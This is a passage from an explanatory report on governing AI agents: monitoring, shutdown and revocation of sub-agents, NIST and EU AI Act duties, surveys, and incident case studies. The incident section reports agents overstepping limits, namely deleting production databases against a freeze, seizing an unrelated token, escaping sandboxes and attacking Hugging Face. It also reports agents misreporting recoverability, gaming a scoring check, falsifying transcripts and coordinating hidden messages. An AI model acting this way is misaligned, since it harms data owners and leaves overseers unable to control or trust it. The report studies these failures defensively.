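| It checks only the 10,000 riskiest actions | 9 | 10 | 47% |

A better detection rate hardly changes the analysts' workload, while a false-alarm rate a hundred times lower would greatly reduce it but may not be possible. The last row shows that the original detector can achieve the same result if it checks only actions such as deletions, payments and messages to outsiders. This assumes that all ten harmful actions are among the 10,000 checked, so the organisation has to know in advance which kinds of action can do damage.

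### A second model as the monitor

Fixed rules can't describe every harmful action, so some organisations have another model judge what an agent does. Anthropic's auto mode works this way. In tests, its full classifier wrongly stopped 0.4% of harmless actions and missed 17% of harmful ones. At those rates, it would stop about eight of the ten harmful actions in the example, along with 4,000 harmless ones. The fast first check alone would stop about nine, along with 85,000 harmless ones. The rates come from two different test sets, so these figures give only a sense of scale.

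An imperfect monitoring model is more practical for blocking actions than for raising alerts, provided that agents can recover from its mistakes. Four thousand alerts a day would overwhelm most security teams. The same number of blocks is easier to manage because a blocked agent can usually try something else without involving a person.

A monitoring model can also share the agent's weaknesses. If it reads the same web page as the agent, text planted there may mislead both. Anthropic withholds tool output from its classifier for this reason. Uber puts its checks in the gateway between its agents and outside models, where they look for prompt injection and remove personal data. Mathew and colleagues don't say how often these checks are wrong.

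Many models write out their reasoning before they act, and a monitor can read this reasoning too. In Dana's case, it might have shown why the agent tried the finance queue first. If an agent wrote that it was following an instruction from a document, a monitor could raise an alert before the next tool call.

Sources disagree about whether to keep an agent's reasoning text. *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2026) recommends that developers log reasoning, including the plans an agent rejected and how retrieved material influenced it. Bindschaedler and colleagues deliberately leave reasoning out, arguing that its form varies between providers and model versions, that it raises privacy and intellectual-property concerns, and that a provider's contract may forbid logging it. They aim to settle disputes, for which a record of actions is stronger evidence. A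 security team looking for early warnings has more reason to keep the reasoning text, even if it does not reliably explain why the agent acted.

Reasoning can also mislead a monitor, which is why Anthropic's classifier doesn't see the agent's explanations. A new model's reasoning may be less informative than the last one's. In September 2026, OpenAI found that GPT-6 Astra's reasoning was harder to monitor. An organisation that relies on monitoring reasoning should therefore retest its monitor whenever it changes models, and keep the checks on tool calls, which don't depend on what a model writes about itself.

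### What it takes to stop an agent

Once an analyst decides that an alarm is real, she has to stop the agent. No single step is enough.

| Step | What it stops | What may continue |
|---|---|---|
| Disable the agent's identity | New access tokens | Calls with access tokens it already holds |
| Wait for access tokens to expire | Calls to services that check them | Work on the agent's own machine |
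| Kill the process | The loop that queries the model and runs tools | Requests already sent, and other copies of the agent |
| Cancel queued work | Messages and jobs that haven't started | Jobs under way in other systems |
| Revoke delegations | Sub-agents that have no other authority | Sub-agents whose systems haven't received the notice |

The order matters because cloud platforms often restart a program that stops unexpectedly. An analyst who only kills the process may find the agent running again a few seconds later. If she disables the agent's identity first, the new copy can't get an access token. She also has to turn off scheduled runs and, if possible, save the agent's files for the investigation before deleting its machine.

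Zhou and Zhang point out that a delegated agent can keep working after its parent has changed plans, and that a cached result can remain available after access to its source is lost. For example, stopping the agent that wrote the quarterly report doesn't stop a review agent that already has the draft.

### Revoking sub-agents

Agents often share a specialist. Suppose an on-call agent and a cost-review agent both delegate work to an investigation agent, which uses a log-reading agent. If the company withdraws the on-call agent's delegation and the system stops everything below that delegation, the investigation and log-reading agents stop and the cost review fails unnecessarily.

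Liu, Yu and Jiang (2026), in *VERA*, propose a more exact rule. They treat the agents as points in a graph *G*, with an arrow for each delegation. Write reach(*G*) for the agents that have at least one unbroken path of delegations from a trusted starting point. Withdrawing delegation *e* should stop only

reach(*G*) ∖ reach(*G* without *e*),

that is, the agents that had authority before and have none afterwards. In the example, this set is empty, because the cost-review agent still authorises the investigation agent, which authorises the log reader.

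If the company withdraws both delegations at once, the investigation agent loses all its authority, so under the rule it must stop. A program that handles each withdrawal separately and combines the results would miss this, because neither withdrawal alone would stop any agent. In tests on randomly generated graphs, this shortcut missed at least one agent in about 21% of cases. A system should therefore calculate the effect of simultaneous withdrawals together.

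A shutdown can easily miss sub-agents at other companies. If the log reader belongs to a supplier, shutting down only the company's own agents leaves the reader running. VERA has each organisation sign the delegations it makes, so the supplier can check for itself which agents have lost their authority.

In replays of recorded workflows, Liu and colleagues withdrew 320 delegations to agents that had another source of authority. VERA kept all 320 agents running, whereas stopping everything below the delegation would have stopped them all. This result follows from the definition, so it mainly confirms that the software works. The workflows were constructed for the study, so they don't show how often companies' agents share specialists.

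VERA's rule suits the end of a project or a withdrawn permission, but it is wrong for an investigation agent that has followed planted instructions, because the cost-review agent's delegation would keep that agent running. Liu and colleagues accept that revoking all of an agent's authority suits cases such as a stolen key. In an emergency, the analyst should revoke all of the investigation agent's authority too, even though the cost review will fail.

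### How much an agent can do before it stops

Suppose an agent starts to cause harm at two actions a second. The organisation takes ten minutes to notice and disable the agent's identity, and the agent has just received an access token that lasts five minutes. It can take up to

2 × (600 + 300) = 1,800 actions.

Of these actions, 1,200 happen before anyone intervenes. Shortening the access token's lifetime to one minute reduces the total to 1,320, while detecting the problem in one minute reduces it to 720. Killing the process as soon as someone notices prevents up to 600 actions, if the agent has no other copies or sub-agents.

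Liu and colleagues calculate how many actions an agent can take after its access is revoked by multiplying its rate of actions by the sum of the access token's life and the delay before every service learns of the revocation. If services check only the token's expiry time, the agent can keep acting until the token expires. If they also check a list of revoked agents at every call, only the delay counts. A 30-second delay would then allow 60 more actions instead of 600. VERA calculates which agents to stop but doesn't deliver the revocation notice, so the organisation needs another system for that.

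Chains of agents can make the wait longer. An agent could call a sub-agent just before its last access token expires, and the sub-agent could exchange that token for a new one valid for another five minutes. If the sub-agent then did the same with a second sub-agent, actions could continue for nearly 15 minutes after the original agent lost its identity, which raises the limit in the example to about 3,000. The token service can prevent this by refusing any exchange whose actor chain includes a disabled agent. Uber's access tokens contain the necessary names, but Mathew and colleagues don't say whether its token service makes this check.

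The calculation also assumes that an analyst sees the right alarm promptly. If that alarm is in the middle of a queue of 1,009, the agent can take another 7,200 actions for each hour it waits there. An organisation can reduce the damage by setting rate limits on the most harmful actions in advance. An agent limited to deleting one record a minute could delete about 15 in the original 15 minutes, however many other actions it took.

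## What do standards and law require, and how many organisations comply?

Companies mostly decide for themselves whether to limit their agents in this way. The US standards agency NIST published a lot of advice about agents in 2026, but no private company has to follow it. The EU's AI Act imposes duties on organisations that use high-risk AI systems, but these duties cover only certain uses and don't start until December 2027. Older laws, such as data protection laws, already apply to whatever an agent does.

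### NIST's questions and the answers so far

NIST's National Cybersecurity Center of Excellence (NCCoE) builds example systems from commercial products and publishes instructions for copying them. In a February 2026 concept paper, Booth and colleagues proposed such a project for agents. They also asked industry six groups of questions, one general and the others on identification, authentication, authorisation, auditing and prompt injection.

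Booth and colleagues ask how a system would work out the sensitivity of combined data, and whether the user may see the result. For example, an employee may have permission to see the directors' travel calendar and the list of law firms the company has hired, but an agent that combines the two could reveal which competitor the company plans to buy. Booth and colleagues also ask whether an agent's identity should be permanent or last only for one task, and how to ensure non-repudiation, which means that people can't credibly deny an action they authorised.

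The paper drew over 600 formal responses, according to *Advancing Standards for Agent Identity* (Galluzzo, 2026), the outline of a conference talk. Spruce Systems (2026), an identity vendor, suggested attaching an agent's identity and permissions to the environment it runs in, along with its storage and network access. In reply to a separate NIST request about agent security, the OpenID Foundation (2026) said the identity systems organisations have put in place do not match what users and agents expect.

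Respondents disagreed about whether to extend existing standards or design new ones. Biometric Update's *Traceable evidence will form the basis of AI agents* reports that Galluzzo, who leads NIST's digital identity programme, said more of them favoured extending existing standards. This isn't a poll, and companies that sell products based on those standards have a reason to prefer them.

In August, Bill Fisher and Ryan Galluzzo of NIST used the comments to list five bad practices in organisations: sharing people's credentials with agents, giving agents long-lived keys, granting them overly broad access, running them under local user accounts, and relying too heavily on human approval. They also warn about elicitation, a feature of the Model Context Protocol that lets an agent ask the user for more information during a task. It is useful for questions such as "Which quarter do you want?",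 but an agent could use it to ask for a password and then impersonate the user.

A reader from Atsign, which makes identity software for agents, replied that people adopt these practices because they are the quickest way to get an agent working. The reader argued that guidance won't change this, so the safe method has to be the easiest one. The comment also advertises Atsign's product, but Uber's decision to build agent identities into its teams' software kit supports the point.

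A second post, *Design Tenets for Agent Identity Management Systems* (Booth, 2026), followed on 27 October. Biometric Update's *NIST sets 10 principles for AI agent identity and authorization* summarises its ten tenets. Each agent should have its own identity, traceable to whoever launched it. Its access should be minimal, temporary and revocable, and people should step in when the stakes are high. The rules about what an agent may do should be separate from its own decisions, and it shouldn't be able to alter the record of its actions.

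NIST acknowledges that current standards and technology don't fully meet every tenet, so a company can't satisfy all ten just by buying the right product. It also treats the tenets as a set. For example, preventing a confused deputy requires delegation, least privilege and fixed access rules together.

The project is still at an early stage. NCCoE's web page for it, *Software and SI Agent Identity and Authorization*, now links to a resource hub and a summary of the comments, and NIST accepts further feedback at any time. "SI" stands for "super intelligence", which federal agencies must use in place of "AI" under an executive order of 29 September. The new name doesn't mean that the project covers more capable agents. Booth and colleagues had limited the project to agents inside enterprises, but NIST has since added consumer uses. The main product will be a practice guide with examples built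 in NIST's laboratories.

### Which of these documents bind anyone

NIST's other guidance on agents is also voluntary. Its *AI Agent Standards Initiative*, launched in February 2026, supports industry standards, open protocols and research into agent identity. The NIST centre that runs the initiative also worked with two other federal agencies on ten practices for responding to incidents in which agents undermine their operators' controls. These include confirming that agents are contained before they resume work. According to ExecutiveGov's *NIST, NSA, CISA Issue AI Incident Response Practices*, they are meant for developers of frontier models during training and evaluation, although much of the advice would also suit a company whose coding agent has caused such an incident.

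NIST's planned control overlays could have more force. SP 800-53 is NIST's catalogue of security controls, and an overlay adapts it to one kind of system. US federal agencies already have to apply controls from the catalogue, so an overlay for AI agents could change what those agencies do and what they require of suppliers. *SP 800-53 Control Overlays for Super Intelligence Systems COSIS* lists one overlay for single agents and another for groups of agents, but in late October the only draft text on the page was an outline for predictive AI.

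| Document | Status in late 2026 | Whom it binds |
|---|---|---|
| NIST's concept paper on agent identity | Draft, with comments received | Nobody |
| NIST's two posts on agent identity | Published | Nobody |
| NIST's practice guide on agent identity | Planned | Nobody |
| NIST's control overlays for agents | Proposed | Nobody yet; could affect federal agencies and their suppliers |
| NIST's guidance on protecting access tokens | Final | No private company by itself |
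| Federal practices for AI incidents | Published | Nobody |
| EU AI Act, duties for high-risk systems | Law, with later starting dates | Organisations that provide or use these systems |

Voluntary documents can still become requirements. The law firm Pillsbury expects that standards from NIST's initiative may influence procurement and how regulators supervise companies. For example, a bank could require its software suppliers by contract to follow NIST's tenets.

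In its forecasts for 2027, SailPoint expects a mandatory US standard for autonomous agents, according to Help Net Security's *In 2027, “the agent did it” stops being an excuse*. SailPoint sells identity software and would benefit from such a standard. Nothing NIST has published about agents so far is mandatory.

### When an agent falls under the EU AI Act

The AI Act regulates systems mainly by their use. A company that uses an AI system under its own authority is a "deployer", and most of a deployer's duties apply only if the system is high-risk. The Act lists high-risk uses in areas such as employment, education, credit and essential services. This classification doesn't depend on whether the system runs in a loop and chooses its own actions.

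| Agent | High-risk? | Reason |
|---|---|---|
| Repairs the login code in auth.ts | Normally no | Writing software isn't a listed use |
| Checks staff requests for software | Probably not | It assesses the software, not the employee |
| Assigns helpdesk tickets by subject | Probably not | The choice doesn't depend on a person's behaviour |
| Assigns tickets by how quickly each employee worked last month | Yes | It allocates work based on individual behaviour |
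| Ranks job applicants | Yes | Recruitment is a listed use |
| Assesses whether a person can repay a loan | Yes | Judging creditworthiness is a listed use |

The two ticket agents could have the same model, tools and permissions, and differ by one line in the prompt. An organisation therefore can't classify its agents from a list of products. It needs to know what each agent is for, so the purpose field in an agent registry is legally important.

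The Act exempts some systems in the listed areas if they pose no significant risk, for example because they perform a narrow procedural task. An agent that only converts applications to a standard format might qualify. The exemption does not cover systems that profile people, and ranking applicants by their personal records would normally count as profiling.

A company can also take on heavier duties by accident. Under Article 25, a company that changes a system's purpose so that it becomes high-risk is treated as its provider, whose duties include a risk-management system, technical documentation and an assessment before use. This applies, for example, if a recruiter prompts a purchased general office agent to rank applicants, a use the supplier never intended. A company that builds a ranking agent for its own use is also the provider. Where staff can create agents without writing code,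 as at Uber, one employee could bring these duties on the company without consulting a lawyer.

### What a deployer has to do

If the company instead buys an agent that the supplier designed to rank job applicants, its main duties are in Article 26. The first is to use the agent according to the supplier's instructions.

The company must assign human oversight to people with the necessary competence, training and authority. A recruiter who isn't allowed to overrule the ranking lacks that authority. The overseer doesn't have to approve every tool call, but needs enough time to examine doubtful cases. The Act also requires providers to design systems so that overseers can stay aware of automation bias, the tendency to rely too much on a machine's output. Anthropic's experiment with permission prompts shows that oversight can achieve little when the overseer approves almost everything.

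The company also has to monitor the agent. Suppose the agent starts giving low scores to everyone who has taken parental leave. If the company has reason to think that this puts people's rights at risk, it must stop using the agent and inform the supplier and the authorities. Ordinary security alerts would probably miss the problem, because the agent is reading the right files and making permitted calls. To find it, the company would have to compare scores across groups of applicants.

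The company must keep the agent's automatic logs for at least six months, unless another law sets a different period. This duty covers only logs the company controls. If the agent runs on the supplier's servers, the company should confirm before buying that it will get the logs it needs. A trace without content might record that the agent scored an application but not which facts it used, so here the company has a reason to record the content too.

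Before using the agent, the company must inform affected workers and their representatives. It must also tell applicants that a high-risk system helps make decisions about them. Breaching a deployer's duties can lead to fines of up to €15 million or 3% of worldwide annual turnover, whichever is higher for a large company.

Article 26 doesn't mention separate agent identities, registries or token budgets, although separate identities and registries make it easier to monitor an agent and keep its logs. Token budgets and sandboxes may reduce harm, but neither would satisfy the duty to provide human oversight.

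The EU has postponed these rules. They now apply from 2 December 2027 instead of August 2026 for the uses in the table, and from 2 August 2028 for AI in products that already need safety approval, such as machinery and medical devices. Systems already in use on the relevant date generally come under the rules only if their design later changes significantly, although public authorities have a separate deadline. It is unclear whether switching an agent to a new model counts as such a change, so a company that updates its agents often shouldn't rely on this exception.

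### Why the organisation stays accountable

The AI Act puts its duties on people and organisations, and an agent can't pay a fine or compensate a customer. In *Moffatt v. Air Canada* (Canada, 2024), the airline argued that it wasn't responsible for wrong fare information from its website chatbot. The tribunal rejected this and ordered the airline to pay compensation. The case concerned a simple chatbot, and the decision doesn't bind other courts, but the same reasoning applies easily to an agent that a company deploys for its own work, because the company chose the agent, gave it access and benefits from what it does.

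A panel covered by Biometric Update pointed out that the law on acting for others, which covers estate agents, for example, was made for human representatives. A human who exceeds her authority may be held responsible herself, but an AI agent can't be, so the question is which of the people and companies around it should be.

A supplier may share the responsibility. Final guidance from NIST and the US cybersecurity agency CISA divides the work of protecting access tokens between the cloud provider and the customer (Help Net Security, *NIST and CISA finalize playbook to stop token theft and forgery*, 2026). The provider protects the keys that sign the tokens, while the customer configures the service and reviews permissions. In one attack, intruders forged access tokens with a stolen signing key and took more than 60,000 emails from a government agency. Careful permissions at the agency would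 not have protected the provider's key. But a company that gives its own agent too much access can't reasonably blame the cloud provider if the agent uses that access to delete records.

Inside the organisation, naming an owner for an agent doesn't make that person responsible for every mistake it makes. For example, Maria Lopez owns the software-request agent. If her team tells it to approve all renewals and it approves one for a banned product, the team is responsible. If an administrator gives the agent permission to install software without telling her, most of the responsibility lies with the administrator.

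Owners also need the authority to suspend their agents and enough time to check them, because a register of owners is useful only if those people can change what the agents do. A manager listed as the owner of 300 agents probably can't check them all. Mark McClain, SailPoint's chief executive, says that "agent accountability is enterprise responsibility". His company sells tools for documenting who owns what.

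### What companies report

SailPoint's research for 2026–2027 found that 79% of enterprises had agents in production, while only 2% had identity controls designed for agents. If both figures cover the same group, at least 77% had agents without such controls. Help Net Security's report doesn't give the number of respondents or the question wording.

The phrase "designed for them" matters because a company could follow NIST's August advice and still truthfully answer that it has no controls designed for agents. It could do so by giving each agent a workload identity and a short-lived access token through the systems it already uses for other software. The same research found that 24% of enterprises "govern agentic security", 12 times as many as have controls designed for agents.

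SailPoint's definition of an agent is also unclear. It reports 45 machine identities for every human one and says that agents make up 22% of non-human accounts. If these figures refer to the same accounts, there are

45 × 0.22 ≈ 10

agents for each human identity. A company with 5,000 staff would have about 50,000. This is hard to believe for a typical company if an agent means a model that chooses its own actions. SailPoint may be counting simpler automated programs, or a few companies with very many agents may be raising the average.

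*Businesses at Work 2026* (Smith, 2026), from the identity company Okta, reports on a 2025 survey of 261 senior executives, in which 91% said their organisations used agents. Only 10% reported a well-developed strategy for managing them, and 32% said they secured agents as rigorously as they did human employees.

With 261 respondents, chance alone doesn't explain the difference between 91% and 10%. For a random sample of size *n* and a reported share *p*, the usual 95% margin of error is

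±1.96 × √(*p*(1 − *p*) ÷ *n*),

which is about 4 percentage points for the 10% figure. But this formula says nothing about bias in who took part. Senior executives may also not know how a particular team's agent logs in, and a 2025 survey is already old for a technology that companies are adopting so quickly.

The four low figures from SailPoint and Okta measure different things:

| Reported share | What respondents have | Would good use of existing identity systems count? |
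|---|---|---|
| 2% (SailPoint) | Identity controls designed for agents | Possibly not |
| 10% (Okta) | A well-developed strategy for managing agents | Only with a strategy as well |
| 24% (SailPoint) | They "govern agentic security" | Probably |
| 32% (Okta) | Security as rigorous as for human employees | Probably |

Spending figures don't show how many organisations comply. IDC's *Agent Governance Has Now Become a Core AI Investment* (2026) reports that enterprises allocate an average of 16.7% of their planned AI spending to security and governance for AI and agents. IDC calls this a strategic priority, but 16.7% is one sixth, which is also the average if respondents split their budgets evenly among six categories. IDC says the share is similar to those for other core layers of AI technology, but its post doesn't give the categories, sample size or question wording. The figure also covers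 plans rather than actual spending, and a company can buy a control without switching it on.

### How far to trust the surveys

SailPoint and Okta both sell the controls that their surveys find lacking, and both benefit from questions that make the gap look large, so their agreement isn't independent confirmation. Okta also reports that 99% of executives consider identity and access management important to adopting AI, though only 52% call it "very important". Respondents are unlikely to tell an identity company that identity management is unimportant.

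Respondents may have the opposite bias, because executives have reasons to make their own organisation look careful. The true share with good controls could therefore be even lower than they report. Nobody can tell from the published figures which bias is stronger.

Evidence from outside these surveys also suggests that controls lag behind adoption. Fisher and Galluzzo, writing for NIST, say that giving agents people's credentials has quickly become a common pattern. NIST doesn't sell identity products, although many of the comments it relied on came from industry. Anthropic's usage data on skipped permission checks also suggest a lag, and they don't depend on what users remember or admit. However, the data cover only one product, and some of the sessions without checks may have run safely inside containers.

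The surveys therefore suggest that many organisations started using agents before they had decided how to manage them. They don't show that 98% have no effective controls, because SailPoint's narrow category may leave out companies that use their existing systems well. They also don't show whether practice is improving, because their questions and respondents differed. None of the three surveys measured compliance with NIST's tenets or the duties in the AI Act.

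A better survey would examine agents directly instead of asking executives for an overall judgement. Independent researchers could draw 100 agents at random from each company's gateway logs and billing records, using the same definition of an agent at every company. They would check whether each agent has its own identity, a current owner and credentials that expire, and whether someone can stop it. If 60 agents have an owner on record but only 35 of those owners reply and recognise the agent, the share with a current owner is 35%. This method would still miss agents that appear in neither source, which are probably among the least well managed.

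## What have incidents shown about these controls?

Four public incidents between July 2025 and July 2026 show some of what happens when a control is missing or fails, which surveys that count the companies with a control don't show. Three involved coding agents that people were using to build or run software. The fourth happened during OpenAI's tests of its models' hacking skills, a setting very different from ordinary office use.

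### Replit and the code freeze

Replit runs a platform where people build software by telling an agent what they want. In July 2025 the entrepreneur Jason Lemkin was testing it. Fortune (2025) reports that the project was under a "code and action freeze", so the agent should not have changed anything in the live system. It deleted the live database anyway, with data on more than 1,200 executives and over 1,190 companies. Fortune doesn't report which task the agent was working on.

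The freeze seems to have been an instruction to the model, with no technical barrier to enforce it. Replit's chief executive, Amjad Masad, wrote that an agent "in development" had deleted data from the production database, and that this should never be possible. If the agent had used a read-only database account, the database would have rejected the deletion.

The agent then wrongly told Lemkin that he couldn't restore the data. In a post that LatestLY reproduced, he wrote that the rollback worked. He lost time but apparently no records, although he might have given up on the data if he had believed the agent.

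The agent also told Lemkin that it had panicked when its queries returned nothing. This is weak evidence of what went wrong, because a model asked to explain a mistake writes a plausible explanation from the text in its context, and this agent had already been wrong about the rollback. A log of its commands and their results would be better evidence.

Masad wrote in a post quoted by The Stack that Replit started separating development from production databases that weekend. The company also improved its rollback and began work on a planning-only mode for the agent. The separation is automatic, but the planning mode helps only customers who remember to use it.

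### PocketOS and the access token in an unrelated file

PocketOS makes software that car rental firms use to manage bookings, payments and vehicles. On Friday 24 April 2026, a Cursor agent running Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.6 was doing a routine task in the company's staging environment, where developers test changes. The founder, Jer Crane, in *An AI Agent Just Destroyed Our Production Data*, describes what happened next:

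1. The agent ran into a credential that didn't match.
2. It chose to solve this by deleting a storage volume at Railway, the company that hosts PocketOS's systems.
3. It searched for an access token that would let it do so and found one in a file that had nothing to do with its task.
4. It sent Railway one deletion request, and Railway deleted the volume that held the production database.

The deletion took nine seconds. PocketOS had created the access token to add and remove web domains, but the token gave access to everything in the company's Railway account.

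Crane says that Railway offered no way to limit such access tokens. Abdelwahab, writing for Railway in *Your AI wants to nuke your database. Guardrails fix that*, says that narrower tokens existed but concedes that the process for creating them didn't make the choice obvious. The Daily WTF points out that even a token for a single project could do anything within one environment. PocketOS could therefore have created a token that worked only in staging, but any token that could change production domains could also delete production data.

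Written instructions didn't help either. Crane says he had configured explicit safety rules for the project. The agent later quoted a rule against running destructive git commands unless the user requested them. The rule didn't mention storage volumes, but a careful employee would have seen that it applied.

Railway already gave people who deleted a volume through its website 48 hours to undo it, but deletions requested through its API took effect immediately. Immediate deletion suited scripts, because people had decided beforehand what the scripts would delete. The agent used the same API but chose what to delete itself.

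Crane alerted Railway's chief executive within ten minutes, which would be a good response time in most incidents but was far too late here. PocketOS restored a backup that was three months old. On Saturday, customers arrived to collect cars from rental firms that had no record of recent bookings, so Crane helped the firms reconstruct the bookings from payment records, calendars and emails.

More than 30 hours after the deletion, Railway still couldn't tell him whether it could recover the data. It eventually recovered the data, and Abdelwahab says that PocketOS has all of it back. Tom's Hardware also reported the recovery. The main loss was therefore the disruption and the emergency work.

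Railway now applies the 48-hour delay to its programming interface too. The delay works even if nobody recognises a request as an agent's or as a mistake. It wouldn't help if an agent overwrote bookings with wrong dates, because that isn't a deletion.

### Kiro and the argument over access settings

In mid-December 2025, engineers at Amazon's cloud division, AWS, let Amazon's coding agent, Kiro, make certain changes to a live system. The Decoder's *AWS AI coding tool decided to "delete and recreate" a customer-facing system* summarises a Financial Times report in which four people familiar with the matter said that the agent chose to "delete and recreate the environment", which interrupted the system for 13 hours. According to the same report, AWS gave the agent the permissions of the engineer operating it, and the engineers didn't need the usual approval from a second person.

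Amazon attributes the interruption to user error, specifically a misconfigured role, which is a set of permissions that a user or program can take on. It says the interruption affected one service in one of its 39 regions, and that no customers enquired about it. The service, Cost Explorer, shows customers what they spend on AWS. Amazon calls the interruption brief but doesn't give its length. It told the Financial Times that the engineer had broader permissions than expected, and that Kiro asks for authorisation by default before it acts.

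Both accounts could be true, since Amazon's statement doesn't deny that Kiro deleted the environment. If both are, the agent chose to delete it and the misconfigured role allowed the deletion to succeed. A person or a script with the same role could have caused the same outage, as Amazon says, but a person might not have chosen to delete a live system in order to change it.

Neither account gives the engineers' exact instructions, so it is also unclear whether Kiro went beyond them. If the engineers asked it to fix the system by any means, deleting and rebuilding may have been within the request.

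AWS has since made peer review mandatory for production access. This does more than correcting one role would, because a reviewer can also question changes the engineer is allowed to make. It will help only if reviewers read the changes more carefully than most people read permission prompts.

Several Amazon employees told the Financial Times that another tool, Amazon Q Developer, had been involved in a second outage. Amazon first said that this incident didn't affect a customer-facing AWS service, and later called the claim that a second event affected AWS "entirely false".

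### The Hugging Face breach

In July 2026, agents from an OpenAI test broke into Hugging Face's platform, where developers share models and datasets. OpenAI was measuring its models' hacking skills with ExploitGym, a benchmark in which an agent has to exploit a flaw in a program and retrieve a secret string, called a flag, as proof. OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026) attributes most of the activity to a research model that the company used only internally. The test ran without many of the safeguards in OpenAI's products.

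Each agent had a sandbox without internet access and was supposed to work alone, but the sandboxes could all reach an internal server that supplied software packages, and that server could reach the internet. The agents exploited previously unknown flaws in the server to get online. They also used the server to leave messages for each other.

*Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt, 2026) examined the incident for METR, an independent organisation that tests AI models. It found that about 1,200 agents had exchanged more than 70,000 messages and files, and that about 700 of those agents took part in the attack on Hugging Face.

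Many of the agents had tasks that were impossible to solve as intended. Before the incident, none of OpenAI's models had ever solved 198 of the 898 tasks, and these 198 accounted for 93% of the tasks that agents discussed in their messages. Most agents had already obtained the correct flag by cheating, but they believed the scoring program would also check how they got it, so they looked for a way around that check. OpenAI's version had no such check, so the attack on Hugging Face couldn't have improved their scores.

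OpenAI describes the agents' search for solutions online as a main cause, while Wijk and colleagues conclude that the agents were mostly trying to learn how the scoring worked. Nobody had asked them to attack Hugging Face, and some of them acknowledged this. One agent wrote that it shouldn't harm real systems without authorisation, but continued after another agent posted "GO". Other agents read the same messages and refused to take part.

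Hugging Face's *Security incident disclosure* (2026) reports unauthorised access to a limited set of internal datasets and several credentials, but no evidence of tampering with public models. According to OpenAI, its agents gained full control of one Hugging Face server and copied some private evaluation data into a public dataset. They also broke into an application belonging to a customer of Modal, another cloud company. Later they gained administrator access to one of OpenAI's own research clusters. OpenAI says this didn't affect its customers' data.

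OpenAI had several chances to stop the agents before they reached Hugging Face. Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026) reported the alert of 27 June, and OpenAI and Hugging Face reported the other events.

| Date in 2026 | What happened | Response |
|---|---|---|
| Late May | An OpenAI team saw agents leaving messages and reaching the internet | The leaders who handled the July outage didn't know how significant the messages were |
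| 27 June | A monitoring tool raised an alert about the agents | On-call staff decided that the evaluation could continue |
| 4–5 July | The agents' activity made the package server fail | Security staff removed exposed credentials and later rebuilt the server, and the tests resumed |
| 8 July | The agents regained internet access and began exchanging messages again | No response reported |
| 11–13 July | The agents attacked Hugging Face | Hugging Face detected the intrusion |
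| 19 July | An alert flagged unusual use of credentials at OpenAI | OpenAI began to stop the runs and made the connection to Hugging Face the next day |

Monitoring detected the agents, but the people who saw the warnings didn't stop the agents. OpenAI says its current system for monitoring reasoning would have alerted its security team more than a day before the breach. That estimate benefits from hindsight, because OpenAI improved the system using what it learned from this incident.

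OpenAI now expects responders to pause an activity if they can't show within 30 minutes that a severe alert is false. Hugging Face's log of the attack contains more than 17,000 events. If these were spread evenly over three days, about 120 would fall in any half hour, so the new rule could have ended the attack near its start. A 30-minute limit would have been too slow at PocketOS, where the damage was complete after nine seconds.

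### What carries over to ordinary companies

Few companies ask thousands of agents to break into software, especially with reduced safeguards, so the number of agents involved is a poor guide to what a finance department's agent might do. In a later test, OpenAI found that agents' tendency to compromise infrastructure could fall more than a hundredfold when they ran with ChatGPT's usual harness and standing instructions. OpenAI measured this itself on one benchmark, and a company with tens of thousands of agents might still see some cases.

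The weakness in the sandbox is relevant beyond OpenAI because many companies also let their coding agents download packages from a shared internal server. Wijk and colleagues say that the agents could exchange messages using only the permissions needed to install packages, so least privilege wouldn't have prevented this. A company that needs its agents isolated from each other has to treat every service they share as part of the boundary.

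Ordinary agents also get impossible tasks, such as fixing a test that is itself wrong or retrieving a file that someone has deleted. If an agent has no acceptable way to give up, it may keep trying other routes. An organisation can tell agents to report such tasks and count an honest report as a success. OpenAI is training its models to make such reports, and it also wants them to distrust unauthorised instructions from other agents. A message from another agent shouldn't count as approval unless an access token or a gateway confirms the sender's authority to give it.

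A company can suffer an attack like the one on Hugging Face without running any agents itself. The attackers started with user credentials that were publicly visible online, and the attack ran over a weekend. Hugging Face detected it because the company was using a language model to sort its security alerts. When staff asked commercial models to analyse the attack, the providers' safety filters blocked the requests, which contained real attack commands. The company instead used an open-weight model on its own computers, and it advises others to have one ready.

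Wijk and colleagues' findings also have limits. OpenAI set the investigation's dates and questions and could remove confidential details. The researchers worked at the company for six days and left much of the analysis of about 1,300 long transcripts to AI agents, which they say are often unreliable. They took no payment but used about $400,000 in free API credits. They also found that agents had falsified parts of about 7% of the transcripts they evaluated, all on a small scale. This supports the advice to keep logs where agents can't change them.

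### Permissions, boundaries and the agent's choice

These incidents had three kinds of cause: overly broad permissions, misconfigured boundaries, and agents that went beyond their instructions. Different people can fix each kind. An administrator can narrow a role in an afternoon. A misconfigured boundary may require the platform's supplier to redesign its product, as Replit did. When an agent goes beyond its instructions, only the model's developer can retrain the model, although a company can switch to another one.

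Kiro is the clearest case of excessive permissions, since Amazon itself blames the role. Replit had no boundary between development and production. OpenAI had built and tested a boundary, but all its agents shared a server that had a route to the internet and flaws nobody knew about. The agents at Replit, PocketOS and OpenAI all did things that nobody had asked for or that someone had forbidden.

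PocketOS had all three problems. The production data would have survived if the access token had covered only domains, if a task in staging couldn't have reached production, or if the agent had asked before deleting anything. Since a change to either the AI's behaviour or its access settings would have prevented the loss, arguing over which one caused such an incident is rarely useful.

Narrower permissions would probably have prevented the damage at Replit, AWS and PocketOS, because those agents used access that someone had left available to them. The agents in the OpenAI breach, however, started with little access and obtained more by exploiting flaws. Axios' *AI's agent containment problem is getting harder* (2026) reports that researchers think better security controls alone won't prevent similar incidents as agents become more capable.

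In the four incidents, the most damaging actions came from agents that were trying to complete a task. None of the incidents began with prompt injection, in which an outsider plants text for the agent to read, so companies that prepare only for that attack would have been unprepared for all four.

### What limited the damage

No account of these cases shows a permission rule, a sandbox or a budget reducing the harm by stopping the agent partway. The ability to undo the damage helped most. Replit's rollback restored Lemkin's data. Railway keeps backups in another location in case of disaster, although Abdelwahab doesn't say outright that the recovery used them.

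Hugging Face's own response came closest to a control that limited harm in progress. It detected the intrusion, revoked the stolen credentials and rebuilt the affected servers. It had already revoked the credentials when OpenAI asked it to (Willison, 2026, *Now we have a timeline of the OpenAI accidental attack*). Revoking them must have limited any further use, but it isn't clear that this ended the attack, because many of the agents' runs stopped early on 12 July for reasons that Wijk and colleagues couldn't determine.

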